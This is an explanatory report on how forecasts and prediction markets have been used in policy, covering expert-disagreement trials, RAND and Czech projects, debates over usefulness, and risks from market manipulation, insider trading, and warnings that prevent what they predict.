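The debate was about whether relations between the US Department of Defense and Silicon Valley would improve over the next five years. *Wisdom of the Crowd as Arbiter of Expert Disagreement* (Page, 2021) describes how CSET recruited 17 people with backgrounds in defence, industry or academia. Staff interviewed them about what a better or worse relationship would look like and what might cause it. They settled on two measures of the relationship, contracts and the Pentagon's access to technical staff,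 and six factors that might affect it, such as employee protests and Chinese military aggression. They picked 19 metrics to represent these measures and factors.

The specialists forecast all 19 metrics and said how a rise in each factor would affect the relationship. Ten specialists expected the relationship to improve, five expected no change and two expected it to get worse. 382 Foretell users also forecast the metrics. This crowd could act as a third party where the specialists disagreed about what would happen, but not where they agreed about the events and disagreed only about their effects.

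The two camps' forecasts differed significantly on three metrics, and the crowd was closer to the less optimistic camp each time.

| Metric | Specialists expecting improvement | Other specialists | Crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans with low confidence in the military, 2024 | 28% | 31% | 31% |
| Annual revenue of five big technology companies, mid-2024 | $2.6tn | $2.3tn | $2.3tn |
| Those companies' annual Pentagon contracts, mid-2024 | $1.9bn | $1.4bn | $1.4bn |

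With 19 metrics, about one would pass the usual 5% test by chance. The revenue result also does little to settle the argument. Four of the ten optimists, and none of the other camp, thought a stronger technology sector would improve the relationship, so only those four would see a lower revenue forecast as bad news. The contracts result is the most useful because contracts are part of what the specialists meant by a good relationship, although the crowd's agreement with one camp doesn't show that the camp was right.

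Page called the trial a proof of concept and didn't report any decision it changed. Several specialists thought the relationship would depend heavily on AI regulation and the Pentagon's culture, which were too hard to measure.

The trial did show one benefit of writing forecasts down. Soon after the specialists answered, new figures showed that annual funding for American technology startups had risen 29% in a quarter, well above what any of them expected. Without a record, they might have persuaded themselves that they had predicted it.

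### What the operators report

RAND's account of its influence in 2024 is self-reported and mostly describes work in progress. RAND said its forecasts had given its researchers a one-year outlook on Russian influence in Germany. Another team was comparing the crowd's forecasts of Chinese chipmaking tools with those of RAND analysts, and expected the results to "help inform proposed policy actions". A third planned to use forecasts in commentaries about Africa. An unnamed part of the US government had also asked for forecasts on several possible crises. RAND did not identify a decision that the forecasts changed in any of these examples.

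The claims for 2025 are even more general. A RAND brochure (2025) says the Initiative helps decision-makers "peer over the horizon", but the published summary gives no examples.

RAND's closing notice gives no reason for ending the programme. According to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Forecasting Platform* (2024), Open Philanthropy made a grant of $3.4 million over two years in August 2024, which RAND's president put towards the platform. The money may have run out, but the timing alone doesn't establish that. In *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, RAND researchers Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026) still recommend adding forecasting to intelligence analysts' existing methods, such as scenario planning.

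A Czech project provides better evidence because its organisers say where it failed. According to its *Forecasting for Policy (FORPOL)*, the think tank Czech Priorities worked with 16 public institutions and departments between October 2022 and March 2023 to write most of a tournament's 54 questions. It then sent the institutions 16 reports with forecasts and the reasons for them.

A few partners acted on the reports. One report was about redesigning debt relief in a country where about 6% of people have debts in arrears. Another gave Slovakia's finance ministry probabilities for extreme economic scenarios, which the ministry wanted for checking its own estimates. Other partners said they had used the forecasts, but Czech Priorities had seen no evidence of it.

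Czech Priorities' *Forecasting in the Czech public administration* reports that it was fairly easy to interest officials, but estimates that only about a quarter of promising contacts see the process through. Officials liked having the forecasters' reasoning, and the paper suggests three to ten pages for a handful of questions. It also recommends choosing issues that get their own policy document, since a few probabilities look odd in one chapter of a long strategy. Officials often asked about the distant future, but such questions take a long time to score and make contests dull. The paper therefore suggests using short-term questions to find good forecasters, then putting the officials' questions to a small group of them.

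### A number without its reasons

A project on AI and nuclear weapons by Metaculus and the Institute for Security and Technology shows the value of those extra pages. In *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape*, Wehsener, Walker and colleagues (2022) asked professional forecasters whether the United States or China would build neural networks into its nuclear command systems by 2028. The change would count only if it was public knowledge by 2038. The median forecasts were 20% for the United States and 15% for China.

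An official who saw only those numbers would probably conclude that the United States was more likely to do it. The forecasters believed the opposite, but expected China to keep it secret. One of them gave these estimates:

- United States: 60% chance of doing it × 35% chance that it becomes public = 21%
- China: 70% × 15% = 10.5%

The project aimed to inform diplomacy that reduces the risk of accidental war, and for that purpose the 60% and 70% figures matter more than the published medians. Wehsener and colleagues planned to develop recommendations later but reported no effect on policy.

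Two years later, the Forecasting Research Institute and Open Nuclear Network surveyed nuclear specialists about the risk of catastrophe and how to prevent it. They planned to present the results at a United Nations side event, according to Open Nuclear Network's *Will Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace* (2024). The plan suggests that diplomats had a chance to hear the forecasts, but it isn't evidence that anyone used them.

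### The argument over usefulness

*Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* makes the sceptics' case. Its author was Manifold's top-ranked forecaster for about a year, so he would gain status if people thought forecasting was useful. He estimates that donors in the effective altruism movement have spent nearly $100 million on it, and says they can't point to demonstrably better decisions, whereas the movement's other spending has bought malaria nets and got hens out of cages. He also argues that if forecasts were valuable, funders would mostly pay teams to answer important questions, but they have mostly paid for platforms and tools.

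One explanation for why good forecasts go unused is that they come too late. Five months before the deadline, RAND's crowd still gave new export controls a 56% chance. A company that waited for the forecast to fall to its closing value of 5% would have had little time left to plan.

Another explanation is that the questions don't matter to decision-makers. *Collaborative Intelligence* argues that the American intelligence tournaments chose questions that were easy to write and settle, at the expense of policy relevance. *Bottlenecks to more impactful crowd forecasting* gives a first-hand account of organisations that wanted forecasts but didn't get useful ones, and mainly blames the questions. The Czech experience suggests that better questions aren't enough. Officials chose the topics there, but there is still no evidence that most partners used the answers.

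Forecasts may also not fit how an institution works. MITRE's *Improving Intelligence Analysis Adopting the Wisdom of the Crowd* (2023) notes that intelligence analysts generally write "likely" or "unlikely" instead of giving numbers, and that their agencies don't routinely compile forecasts and outcomes. An official who receives a 30% forecast from a website can't easily compare it with an analyst's "unlikely". Other people want an argument they can examine. Ben Landau-Taylor of Bismarck Analysis titled his essay on the subject "Probability Is Not A Substitute For Reasoning", according to the EA Forum Podcast.

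The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute replied in *Comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop*. He agrees that forecasts work best alongside detailed research, and that experts and superforecasters have often underestimated AI progress. But he says the institute has advised senior US national security officials and influenced AI companies' scaling policies, which set out the safeguards the companies will adopt as their models become more capable. Most details of this work are confidential.

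His best public example is a grant programme. Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament expected AI systems to reach top scores on most existing benchmarks within a few years. They also found that progress on those benchmarks explained little of their disagreement about AI's impact. The funder Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, then invited proposals for better benchmarks. The institute was told that the tournament had partly inspired this, and the funder's announcement cites the tournament. The link between the forecasts and this decision is plausible, though Coefficient Giving also funds the institute and was already interested in AI.

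Several readers weren't satisfied. One pointed out that influencing a policy doesn't necessarily improve it. Another feared that superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk had weakened companies' policies. The chief executive answered that this work mostly concerned biological weapons and cyberattacks, where superforecasters and specialists largely agree. He has shown the confidential cases to the institute's funders, which is a reasonable way to account for their money, but everyone else must rely on his word.

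Supporters also hope that forecasts can provide early warning. A probability that jumps from 2% to 15% might get an official's attention before the news does. This is hard to test for rare disasters. Metaculus' *If there's a fatality from an offensive nuclear detonation by 2024* asked whether the site's forecast of such an attack would have exceeded 20% for a day in the week before it. The median answer from 87 forecasters was 50%. There was no attack, and Metaculus annulled the question.

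### Pushing a number to influence policy

If officials do start to rely on forecasts, other people will have more reason to distort them. A small crowd is an easy target. Suppose 12 people each give a chip rule a 20% chance, and three campaigners who want the rule to look inevitable join and say 95%. The mean rises to 35%:

(12 × 20% + 3 × 95%) ÷ 15 = 35%

The median stays at 20%, which is a good reason to use it. Giving more weight to people with strong records also helps, because campaigners would have to forecast honestly for a long time before their forecasts counted for more. A bad score won't deter someone who cares more about the law than about their ranking.

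Real money makes this kind of manipulation more expensive. To hold the price of a contract at 35 cents when it is worth 20, a campaigner has to buy from everyone willing to sell at that price. If they sell her 100,000 contracts, she pays $35,000 for contracts worth $20,000 on average. Her expected loss of $15,000 goes to the people who bet against her, which gives better-informed traders a reason to correct the price.

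This defence depends on traders with enough knowledge and money to bet against the manipulator. Many AI policy markets are small, and $15,000 isn't much to a company that might save millions if a bill fails. A market price can also look more authoritative than a poll of 15 people, so successfully manipulating a market may do more damage.

### Trading on secrets

AI companies' staff know about training runs, security breaches and release dates before the public does, and officials know about upcoming rules. In January 2026, an anonymous Polymarket account made more than $400,000 from bets that Nicolás Maduro would lose power in Venezuela. The account had placed the bets shortly before US forces captured him. Early the same year, OpenAI dismissed an employee for using confidential company information in connection with prediction markets.

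Some of the rules against insider trading are older than these markets. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 forbids US federal employees to use non-public government information for personal gain in futures and swaps, and the CFTC treats event contracts as swaps. In March 2026, Kalshi and Polymarket both tightened their own rules. These rules are hard to enforce when accounts are anonymous, and an employee can pass a tip to a friend.

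A serious argument for letting insiders trade is that they make prices more accurate. If a laboratory were hiding a dangerous incident, a rising price might be the public's first warning. But insider trading could also reveal a military operation. Outsiders who keep losing to insiders will also eventually stop trading, and the market will lose their knowledge. For anyone studying forecasting skill, insiders' winnings are misleading because they reflect access rather than judgement.

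Knowing a secret doesn't guarantee a profit. Anyone who bet on Yes because they knew about Strategy's bitcoin sale would have lost, since the company disclosed the sale a day too late. An insider who also knew the disclosure date would have known better how to bet.

Real money makes this problem worse. Sites that award points instead give insiders much less reason to exploit a secret, and could invite them to forecast openly, with a label showing where they work.

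### Betting on something you can cause

Some traders don't need inside information because they can influence the result. In February 2026, Kalshi disclosed that it had fined and suspended a candidate for governor of California who had bet on his own candidacy. In AI governance, a developer could decide whether a training run passes 10²⁷ FLOP, and a committee chair could decide whether a bill gets a vote before the deadline.

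The temptation depends on the size of the bet. A trader who holds 50,000 contracts, each paying $1 for Yes, and can raise the chance of Yes from 20% to 60% expects to gain:

50,000 × (0.60 − 0.20) = $20,000

She profits from intervening if it costs her less than that. A limit of 5,000 contracts would cut her gain to $2,000.

Incident counts are particularly easy to manipulate because anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database. When a count is close to a question's threshold, a trader could search old news for genuine incidents the database had missed and submit enough of them to change the answer. These reports would improve the database, and its editors would have no reason to reject them, but the question's outcome would reflect the trader's effort. A question about breaches by AI agents is more worrying because it could reward someone for causing a breach.

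To make manipulation harder, exchanges can limit the size of bets and exclude people with obvious influence over the outcome. Question writers can favor outcomes that need many people's agreement, such as an Act of Congress. Influence can sometimes be useful, because a company that bets it will publish its incident reports on time has another reason to do so. People are much less tempted to manipulate outcomes or exploit secrets for points than for money.

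### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A forecast can also turn out wrong because someone acted on it sensibly. Suppose an AI system that manages drug orders at a hospital has a 60% chance of causing a serious incident within six months, and an incident would cost $2 million. The regulator can order safety checks for $200,000, which would cut the chance to 10%, and will do so if the published forecast is at least 40%.

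| Published forecast | Regulator's response | Resulting chance of an incident | Expected halved Brier score | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | 60% | 0.49 | $1.2m |
| 40% | Orders checks | 10% | 0.18 | $0.4m |
| 60% | Orders checks | 10% | 0.34 | $0.4m |

The 60% warning saves $800,000 on average. Its expected score is:

0.1 × (1 − 0.6)² + 0.9 × (0 − 0.6)² = 0.34

That is worse than the 0.25 she would score by always saying 50%. The forecaster would get her best score by saying exactly 40%, just enough to make the regulator act. No forecast can be accurate, because the risk stays at 60% if she says less than 40% and falls to 10% if she says 40% or more.

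If she is one of many forecasters, she may instead be tempted to leave the warning to others. Once she expects their warnings to trigger the checks, she can forecast 10% and expect a score of 0.09. She then looks wiser than the people who gave the warning, who seem like alarmists.

The usual remedy is to ask for two conditional forecasts, one assuming the regulator orders checks and one assuming it doesn't. The forecaster can then honestly answer 10% for the first and 60% for the second. But if the regulator acts, the resolver has to annul the second question, so the 60% forecast that prompted the action never gets a score.

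The regulator could test the warning if many hospitals used the same system. Suppose 100 do, and inspectors can reach only 50 in the first six months. If they choose those 50 at random and the warning was right, about 30 of the unchecked hospitals should have an incident, compared with about five of the checked ones. The test requires no extra inspections when inspectors can't visit every hospital at once, but it isn't possible for a single national law or a catastrophe.

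Real money doesn't solve the problem. A contract might be worth 60 cents without checks and 10 cents with them. If the regulator orders checks only when the price is at least 40 cents, traders will sell at 45 cents, because they expect checks, and buy below 40 cents, because they don't. If traders expect checks whatever the price, they will keep it near 10 cents, and a new official who doesn't know why it is so low might cancel the checks.
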